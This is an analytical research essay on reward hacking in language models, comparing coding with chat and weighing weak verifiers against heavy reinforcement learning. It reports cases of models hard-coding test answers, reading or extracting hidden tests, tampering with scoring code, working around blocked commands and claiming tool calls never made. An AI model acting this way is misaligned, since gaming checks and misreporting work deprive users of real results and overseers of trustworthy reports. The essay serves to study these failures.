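# Weak verifiers or heavy reinforcement learning: why language models misbehave more in coding than in chat

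## The pattern to be explained and why its causes are hard to separate

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or test it but fails the task that the measure stands for. Researchers have found it in large language models mostly in programming and in agentic work, where a model uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps. They have found much less of it in ordinary conversation.

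Coding and conversation differ in at least two ways that could explain why models misbehave more in coding. Automatic checks score most coding work, and a model can often pass them without doing the work. Developers have also applied far more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to coding than to conversation. Because these two differences occur together, we can't tell which is responsible just by comparing coding with chat. If the checks are the cause, developers can repair them and go on training as before, but repairs will not be enough if the cause is the amount of training.

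### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, drawn from the web, books, code and other documents. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then produced text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

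A verifier is whatever assigns the reward in training, whether a test suite, an answer checker, a reward model, an AI judge or a human rater. Pretraining has no verifier. The model learns only to predict existing text, and nobody scores what it writes.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses, so the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million. Here too, the model imitates examples and receives no reward. A verifier can still influence this stage if developers use one to choose the examples. DeepSeek created roughly 800,000 examples for its R1 model by sampling from a version that had already gone through reinforcement learning and filtering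 the outputs.

In reinforcement learning proper, the model writes whole responses, a verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the score from a reward model. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which one they prefer. If r(x, y) is its score for response y to prompt x, it puts the probability that raters prefer response a to response b at

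P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The language model π then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that moves far enough from π_ref will produce bad responses that score well.

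Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the outcome. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one; for code, it runs tests. In the agentic version described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the model receives a snapshot of a real software repository and a description of a bug, and the reward depends on hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. No person has to read the result, so developers can run this kind of training for a long time.

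*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) collects figures that give a sense of how much reinforcement learning has grown. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, for which Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR, had a small run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then spent 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model. The open model Olmo 3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on more than 200 GPUs, and according to Lambert its performance was still rising when the run had to stop.

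A single released model usually goes through both kinds of training. The last stage of R1's training, for example, mixed checked rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. Comparing how such a model behaves in coding and in chat therefore means comparing the results of two training regimes in one network.

### What counts as a hack

Suppose a developer wants a function that says whether a given year is a leap year, and the visible tests try 2023, 2024 and 2100. A program that stores the three expected answers and returns them passes every test but is useless for any other year. In this report, such a program is called a false positive, which means a wrong or unintended response that the verifier accepts. If a model submits the program and receives the reward, the model has hacked. The hack rate is the share of all attempts that are hacks.

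Verifier weakness is how much wrong output a verifier accepts, counting only output that the model being trained can produce. A gap in a test suite therefore doesn't matter as long as the model never writes an incorrect program that passes because of it. The same suite can become weak if developers train a more inventive model or give the model access to the test files.

Real cases are harder to classify than the leap-year function. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a directory where the agents could read and edit the tests, and withheld up to ten more tests per problem. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, wrote a program that used exhaustive search for inputs up to three and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that the answer to most of the large test cases was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues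 call this a "heuristic solution" and do not count it as reward hacking, because it might be the model's best effort at a problem it could not solve.

Published rates of hacking can differ severalfold depending on whether researchers count attempts or only successes, and whether they count heuristic solutions. On the 145 problems whose tests were fair, Claude Code hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of runs and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. About four in five of those heuristic programs failed the visible tests, so a verifier running those tests would have given them no reward. Three passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the test cases were badly distributed.

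Most of the published cases come from evaluations, in which the model earns no reward. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, notes this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It treats cheating on a test as evidence of what the model learned in training, on the presumption that its tests resemble the training environments. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner prefer the term "specification gaming" for behavior after training that scores highly on an evaluation and that neither developers nor users intended. Inferring what happened in training from test results is reasonable but indirect, and there are fewer direct observations of hacks during training.

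### The extent of the pattern

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is the broadest recent collection of cases. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Its timeline of models' attempts to cheat on tests during 2026 has six entries, all from coding or agentic work. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a METR benchmark. In a web-research test, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, with two recorded successes and sixteen failures. The company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on repository repairs, and the auditor judged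 that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving it. In the two entries about OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden test material, and models attacked the Hugging Face repository in July, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

Rogero chose these cases to make a point about danger, and a list of incidents doesn't show how often models misbehave. METR's own reports come closer to giving rates. In 2025, it found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its large set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 traced through the running program to find the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned that answer, and turned off the synchronization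 that the timing depended on.

A year later, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

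o3 cheated forty times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, though it was the same model with the same training history. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and perhaps gave o3 the idea. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and the surrounding software was different. Its 2026 report also warns that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change cheating rates. So a gap this large can arise without any difference in training, and some of the gap between coding and chat may arise in the same way.

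Other sources also report that the cases cluster in coding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists hard-coded outputs and copied reference implementations as common in software tasks, and connects agentic hacking with supervision that rewards only the outcome. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write that reasoning models exploit rule-based specifications "most commonly in coding settings". Gui carefully removed every route to the answer from a set of repository tasks and found that nearly every coding model tested still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but the study observed finished models and did not examine their training.

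The problem also occurs in conversation. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed a fixation on goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned such creatures. The language models learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained later models on their outputs. This was harmless, but it is the kind of false positive one would expect from a learned verifier. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is arguably another example, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count it as a well-documented form of gaming. They also found gaming in non-coding settings they built, such as customer service and sales, and found more of it after reasoning training in both coding and non-coding tasks. The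 difference between coding and chat is therefore one of degree, and it would look smaller if every flattering answer counted as a hack.

Differences in model capability don't provide a simple explanation either. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that they do, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. Gabor and colleagues saw no significant trend over time, and a decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they caution that on a fixed set of problems hacking may have moved to harder tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, declines to infer any general effect of scale from hacking rates across models. That seems right, because models from different developers differ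 in size, data, verifiers and training length all at once, so ranking them by capability doesn't show which had more reinforcement learning.

### Two causes that arrive together

Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together in the available cases, so that the effect of one looks the same as the effect of the other. Here the first is verifier weakness. The second is dose, the amount of reinforcement learning, which researchers measure by training steps, by compute or by KL divergence from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before that training. Crossing the two gives four combinations:

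| | Light reinforcement learning | Heavy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak verifier** | A short run against a test suite with holes in it | Coding and agentic work: long runs against tests that a model can game |
| **Strong verifier** | Chat, roughly: shorter runs, with a KL penalty, on responses that raters can mostly judge | Long runs on mathematics problems with known final answers |

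Coding combines a weak verifier with heavy reinforcement learning, while chat combines a stronger verifier with lighter training. Suppose models hack in 10% of coding attempts and 1% of chat responses. If verifier weakness were the only cause, the hacking rate would also be 10% on tasks with a weak verifier and light training, and 1% on tasks with a strong verifier and heavy training. If the amount of training were the only cause, those two rates would be swapped. If hacking required both a weak verifier and heavy training, both rates would be 1%. More data on coding and chat can't distinguish these explanations, because all three fit the rates for coding and chat. Distinguishing them requires data on the other two combinations.

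Weak verifiers and heavy reinforcement learning occur together because automatic checking contributes to both. An automatic check is easy to run, so developers can train against it for a long time, but with no human reading the code, a wrong program can pass. Confidence in the verifier has also led developers to loosen the limits on training. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, as training runs grew longer than in RLHF and the reward became less prone to over-optimization. The verifier and the amount of reinforcement learning therefore changed in the same models at about the same time.

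Chat's place in the table is marked "roughly" because it is open to dispute. Lambert's slides describe the reward in RLHF as a learned proxy and the reward in RLVR as exact, which would give chat the weaker verifier. That description fits mathematics better than code. A test run reports exactly whether the tests passed, but passing them is only a proxy for a correct program. A coding agent that can edit files, read the tests or search a repository's history also has more ways to reach a false positive than a chatbot that can only write a reply.

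Still, anyone who argues from the contrast between chat and coding must first establish which cell chat belongs in. If it belonged in the top-left cell, with a weak verifier and light training, chat and coding would differ only in the amount of training, and the rarity of documented hacks in chat would be evidence that the amount of training is what matters.

The table omits a difference that comes from pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to code largely from code and programmers' writing about it, but learns to converse mostly from ordinary prose and dialogue. To fool one of METR's scorers, o3 replaced a function in the scoring program while the program was running. Programmers routinely use that technique for legitimate purposes, especially testing, and the pretraining data presumably contain many examples. A model may therefore start reinforcement learning with more usable tricks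 for code than for chat, regardless of the verifier or the length of the run.

Three explanations follow from these differences:

- The **evaluator-advantage explanation** holds that training works where the evaluator can tell good output from bad and fails where it cannot, so that coding models misbehave because their verifiers are weak.
- The **optimization-dose explanation** holds that misbehavior grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, so that coding models misbehave because developers optimized them hardest there.
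- The **pretrained-prior explanation** holds that reinforcement learning mostly selects behavior the model already had from pretraining, so that the hacks were available before the first reward.

"Evaluator-advantage" and the other two labels refer to views, not schools of thought. The views are compatible up to a point, since a hack can spread in training only if the model sometimes produces it, the verifier accepts it and the run lasts long enough to reinforce it. The disagreement is over which of these conditions explains the difference between coding and chat.

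## The view that models misbehave where their verifiers are weak

The evaluator-advantage explanation builds on an older idea in AI safety research, that judging work usually takes less effort than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made this one of two stated assumptions behind a plan for training AI systems on human judgments. They wrote that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" could mean less labor, fewer insights or lower computational complexity. If this assumption holds, people can train a system to do tasks they cannot do themselves, because they only have to recognize success.

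Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, defended the idea at greater length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), with examples from mathematics, sport, consumer products and employment. Another of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because such conferences reject most submissions, so two committees deciding at random would also agree more than half the time. Paul Christiano, another early developer of RLHF, made a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than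 Capabilities* (2024) applies the same reasoning to human values, arguing that people can easily tell whether an imagined situation would be good but find it much harder to bring about.

Chat training fits this view. A rater can read a reply in a minute or two and notice that it is rude, evasive or off topic, even if they couldn't write a better one. Leike points out that InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough that people could have labeled every episode by hand.

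Leike and Christiano were asking whether people could supervise future AI systems. The evaluator-advantage explanation extends their argument to why coding models cheat more than chatbots. According to this explanation, where a model can produce a wrong answer that passes the check, training pushes the model toward it.

Leike saw that the advantage has limits. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult. Output designed to deceive is harder to judge than honest output, and a reviewer who isn't allowed to run a suspicious program might find it easier to rewrite the program than to find its hidden flaw. Leike also expected models to eventually learn to fool human evaluators.

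### Verifiers that a model outgrows

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that for coding agents, reliably checking a complex program is now harder than writing it. Users rarely state everything they want, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Training makes the problem worse, because the model learns to exploit any difference between what the check tests and what the user intended.

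The team wants a verifier that is practical to run at scale, reflects what the user wants, and stays reliable under optimization. Existing verifiers mostly manage two of the three. Expert reviewers understand the intention and are hard to fool, but they cannot read every attempt in a training run. AI judges can run at scale and assess work broadly, but a stronger model can exploit them. Tests can also run at scale and are fairly hard to fool on what they check, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". An expert with a few hours to review the work may therefore still have the advantage that Leike described, while the verifier that developers actually use in coding lacks it.

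In the team's own training data, retrieving an existing solution was still associated with extra reward after the engineers had closed the shortcuts they knew about. They had removed later commits from repository histories, so that the model could not look up the fix, and cut off network access where a task did not need it. They then reviewed attempts by Qwen-Turbo, 60% of which passed the tests. Only 4% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 47% of attempts that tampered with the tests. These are correlations, and a model might tamper more on tasks it is failing anyway.

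Adding tests would not stop a model from copying the original fix, because the copied patch is correct and the problem is how the model got it. The Qwen team therefore separates ordinary false positives, which come from gaps in the tests, from cases where the agent seeks out leaked information. It concludes more generally that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. Christiano had similarly doubted in 2022 that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He was most hopeful about rewards that become more capable as the model does.

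### How many coding tasks accept a wrong solution

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the tests for coding tasks accept a wrong solution. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass a task's existing tests while changing what the program does, then ran each patch against those tests. If the first attempt failed, Rajan gave the model the failure logs and had it try again, for up to three rounds. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed.

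In the first version of the audit, 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, were hackable. The often-repeated figure that 25 to 28.5% of such tasks accept a wrong solution comes from these counts. Rajan later compared the successful patches with the correct fix and found that three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks had passed only with the correct fix itself, which lowered the SWE-bench rate to 22.4%. Rajan could not do the same check for R2E-Gym because those patches no longer existed. Both samples are small, but a rate of roughly one task in five is high for a signal that developers treat as ground truth.

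Rajan also looked for evidence that weak tests raise scores in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and describes what remained after pooling several runs as real but modest. In the first comparison, models passed hackable tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks that programmers had rated equally difficult, and 123 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in that direction. That result did not hold up, because labeling tasks hackable at random produces a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistaken tasks cut the gap to 7.6 points. Labels from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave a gap of 28.6 points, but nearly all of it reflected how easy a task was to pass by any means, correct or not.

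The training data provides better evidence. In SWE-smith, a public set of attempts at repository repairs, Rajan found 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 attempts, or about 6%. AI models made the final judgments and no person checked them, but 290 of the 324 wrong fixes now fail a test that the correct fix passes. Some wrong solutions are as crude as the leap-year program. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark that had already gone through a 404-hour repair, one patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

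Rajan's audit shows that coding verifiers accept a lot of incorrect work. There is no equivalent audit of chat verifiers, so Rajan's results cannot show that coding verifiers are weaker than chat verifiers.

### Exact tests with gaps in them

Many researchers would expect chat to have the less reliable verifier, because a test gives the same result every time, while two people reading the same reply often disagree. If they are right, the evaluator-advantage explanation seems to predict more misbehavior in chat, but models misbehave more in coding.

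*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, supports this view, describing learned reward models as easier to game than program-checked rewards. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further, arguing that human raters, reward models and AI judges all eventually reward false claims if a model trains against them hard enough, and that only formal domains, such as proof checking and program execution, have verifiers that do not. Experimental support comes from mathematics, where *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that one AI verifier's rewards diverged from a stronger judge's after about 450 training iterations, while the other verifiers' rewards stayed close to the judge's.

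Defenders of this view reply that the objection confuses precision with coverage. A verifier is precise if its verdicts are right about the things it checks. Its coverage is how much of the intended task it checks. A test run is precise but covers only the tested inputs. *What Broke & Why* itself limits its claim to cases where "the proxy equals the goal". Jason Wei, whose *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* emphasizes how trainable checkable tasks are, calls code quick to check only if the tests have "ample coverage".

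A verifier's coverage can fail badly. Rajan found two training tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes that a programmer had submitted with the bug fix, so a patch that ignored the bug earned full reward. *Veritas* (2026) describes a refund agent that company policy requires to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards. The task doesn't mention these duties, so a check written from the task alone would miss them. *Veritas* also cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. A human rater is less precise than these tests but reads the whole reply and can object to a fault that nobody listed in advance.

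Exactness can even make a verifier's gaps more harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that if a test suite accepts a wrong program once, it accepts it every time. Random errors largely cancel out over a training run, and research that Zhang cites found little damage when up to 15% of verdicts were randomly wrong. Errors from a fixed gap don't cancel out, so the model can keep collecting the same undeserved reward. The direction of the error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that training against a verifier that errs toward acceptance reduced true performance in every replication. A verifier that wrongly rejects good work slows learning but does not reward bad work.

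This answers the objection for human raters, but it is less convincing for RLHF in practice, where a reward model replaces the raters during training. A reward model is also a fixed program, so its mistakes persist just as a test suite's do. The goblins in ChatGPT came from such a mistake. If chat models still exploit their reward models less, the reason may be that developers stop training earlier and penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which would support the optimization-dose explanation.

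### Weakness relative to the model

A verifier's weakness depends on the model as well as on the tests, because only wrong output that the model can produce counts toward it. Using the same tests for 49 SWE-bench tasks, Rajan found 22.4% of the tasks hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and 32.0% with the newer Sonnet 5.5, a difference of about five tasks. The figure for Sonnet 5.5 rose to 57.8% when the model could also see thirty lines of the correct fix, but a model in training would not normally see the fix, so 32.0% is the more relevant number.

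One way to put a number on weakness is to take the share of a model's wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. Then

hack rate = (share of attempts that are wrong) × (share of wrong attempts accepted).

Suppose that early in training a model gets 60 of 100 attempts wrong and 3 of those 60 pass, so the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts. Later the model gets only 20 wrong, and again 3 pass. The verifier now accepts 15% of wrong attempts, which makes it three times as weak by this measure, although the hack rate is still 3% of all attempts. The acceptance rate rose because the model makes fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch. If the model then learns to read the answers out of the test files, the hack rate will rise too.

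The explanation can become true by definition. Every hack is a wrong or unintended response that the verifier accepted, so someone can always look at a hack afterwards and call the verifier weak. Weakness calculated from the model's own hacks is just the hack rate in another form. Researchers can test the view only if they measure weakness in some other way, preferably in advance.

Zhang did this on a small scale. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the base model and counted those that passed the roughly three original tests for each task but failed about a hundred extra ones. Tasks with more of these solutions tended to be the ones where wrong code earned reward more often during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, and 0.79 after allowing for difficulty. A correlation near zero would have counted against the view. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters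 and trained for only 400 steps, and the rate of rewarded wrong code did not grow. We therefore can't tell from this result whether an audit made before training still predicts much once a model has become far more capable. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the audit during training, with an attacker separate from the model.

Even a good measure of a verifier's weakness shows only how much opportunity models have to misbehave, and they do not take every opportunity. On the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark, Rajan found a way to hack 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The ratio between these rates means little, because both counts are lower bounds and one counts tasks while the other counts patches. Still, something besides the verifier must help determine whether a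 model exploits a gap.

If a verifier's weakness is measured relative to the model, this view also moves closer to its main rival, which blames the amount of training. In one of the Qwen team's training runs, the pass rate could stay high while the rate of successes without a detected shortcut fell sharply late in the run. The team interprets this as the model outgrowing its verifier. The same curve also fits the rival view, since shortcuts spread as training went on.

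The two views imply different results when developers change the verifier but keep the base model and the amount of training the same. If weak verifiers are the cause, repairing the verifier should remove the misbehavior in both chat and code, and adding gaps to a sound mathematics verifier should produce misbehavior in mathematics. The repair has to be in place from the start of training, because a model that has already learned to look for shortcuts may keep looking after they are gone.

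The Qwen team reports a result that this view predicts. When the team added a monitor that penalized shortcuts during training, the share of attempts that passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. The share that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor to count shortcuts, so any success that relied on a shortcut the monitor missed was counted as a success without one. A stricter test would count the remaining shortcuts with a method not used in training. If many remained after an independent audit had found the repaired verifier sound, that would be strong evidence against the evaluator-advantage explanation.

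## The view that models misbehave where they were optimized hardest

Nearly every verifier accepts some bad responses. According to the optimization-dose explanation, a model exploits these mistakes more the longer and harder developers train it. Early in training, doing the task better is usually the easiest way to score higher. Later, honest improvements become harder to find, and more of the remaining gains come from exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

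The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a mathematical version, proved by Skalse and colleagues in 2022. Apart from trivial cases, a model that optimizes one reward is guaranteed never to do worse on another only if the two rewards rank all possible models in the same order. No practical test suite meets that condition. But the result shows only that harmful ways of raising the score exist, and a training run may never reach them.

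The type of training may matter too. A model that learned mostly by imitating people should have roughly human faults, but reinforcement learning can strengthen behavior that no person would show. More reinforcement learning should also give the score more influence over the model.

Lambert comes close to this view, but attributes misbehavior to heavy reinforcement learning combined with a faulty verifier. In *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that over-optimization happens "when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function". The article describes o3 as the product of further scaling up reinforcement learning, and connects that training with the model's hacking and its claims to have taken actions it never took. Lambert guesses that training sometimes rewarded a fake tool call as if it were real, and that the model then kept making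 them. In a slide from *The art of the model*, Lambert blames Claude 3.7's cheating on too much "reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards on imperfect training data".

### How much reinforcement learning models received

Few developers publish their training budgets, but the available figures show large differences.

| Training run | Amount | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, RLHF | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
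| DeepSeek-V3 chat model, all training after pretraining | 5,000 GPU hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RLVR | 101,000 GPU hours | 3.8% |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5, a coding model | Not given | More than 100% |

The InstructGPT figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Pretraining GPT-3, the model underlying InstructGPT, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

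The two DeepSeek models make the best comparison because they started from the same pretrained model. The chat model's 5,000 GPU hours included supervised fine-tuning, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides the 147,000 GPU hours mentioned earlier into 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning examples. R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, therefore used about twenty times as many hours as the chat model.

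R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million responses, compared with about 300,000 for InstructGPT. R1-Zero's responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in training.

Reinforcement learning budgets have grown. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, wrote in 2025 that laboratories still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model, and attributes the figure to Cursor.

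R1-Zero's KL penalty was also loose. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's movement but couldn't keep it near its starting point. The recipe in *Budget Internalization* (2026), an RLVR study, has no KL penalty.

DeepSeek deliberately limited how long it trained R1 against its chat reward models. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400, because it had found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". In one run, the trained model's score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while its performance on competitive programming problems from Codeforces fell. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, saying that models hack them during large-scale training.

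This is good evidence for part of the dose explanation. At least one developer, DeepSeek, expected its chat verifier to fail under longer training and stopped early. Models may look well behaved in chat partly because other developers did the same. But DeepSeek also trained longest where it trusted the verifier most, so its case doesn't separate the effect of training length from that of verifier quality.

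### The over-optimization curve

The best-known measurements of how the amount of optimization matters come from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the measure of true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those comparisons.

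Gao and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of the smaller reward models, without a KL penalty. The gold reward at first rose and later fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

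where the logarithm is natural and the starting model's reward is zero. The constant α describes how much true reward the model gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly over-optimization eats into that gain. The formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

The reward peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero when log d = α/β, or d = e^(α/β).

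With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72 (a KL divergence of about 7.4). It falls back to zero at d ≈ 7.39 (a KL divergence of about 54.6). At that point the model is no better than it was before reinforcement learning, although it scores much higher on the reward model it was trained against.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits some methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, and the curve's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve.

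It is less clear that the curve describes coding models. Gao and colleagues measured average quality, which can fall without any increase in the hack rate as defined here. They also warned that the curve might stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate the reward. A good response can usually earn a still higher score from a reward model, but a program that passes every test already has the maximum score, so more training does not favor replacing it with a hack unless the hack passes more reliably. The pressure to hack should be strongest on tasks that the model can't otherwise pass.

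### The reward model's part in the curve

The main objection to using this curve as evidence for the dose explanation is that α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, but β fell as the reward models grew. Reward models trained on more data also led to higher gold reward and less over-optimization, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

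A modest improvement in the verifier can make a large difference. Here are the invented values again, next to those for a better reward model with β = 0.4:

| d | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.5 | True reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.18 | 148.4 | −3.05 | 0 |

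At a KL divergence of 20.1, the model with the weaker verifier is well past its best, while the one with the better verifier has just reached its best. A divergence of 20.1 is therefore too much only for the weaker verifier, though someone who saw only that verifier's model would conclude that it is too much in general.

Aouad and colleagues make the dependence explicit. In their analysis, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

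√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimization risks making the model worse. The usable divergence grows slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 6.2 to log M.

The predicted effect of M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward in tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and three much smaller reward models. However, the tests used responses that were sampled from a fixed model and then picked or reweighted, without training the model, so it is still uncertain whether the prediction holds for reinforcement learning.

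Defenders of the dose explanation can accept all this. The verifier determines where the peak is, but the model passes it only if developers keep training. For any β above zero, the formula eventually gives a negative reward, so a better verifier allows more training before the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the example, cutting β by a fifth multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 2.7. If training budgets grow by more than that, models can still end up further past the peak than before.

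Another result from Gao and colleagues supports the defenders' view. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter language model against the same reward model, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and it over-optimized by about the same amount. The more capable model did not exploit the reward model sooner, although one might expect it to if verifiers weaken as models improve. But the experiment compared two sizes of GPT-3-era model, and neither could edit a test file.

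On balance, the curve is better explained by the amount of training and the verifier together than by the amount of training alone. It shows that too much training against a fixed, imperfect verifier does harm, and that how much is too much depends on the verifier.

### Steps, compute and distance

The three measures of dose can disagree about which of two models had more.

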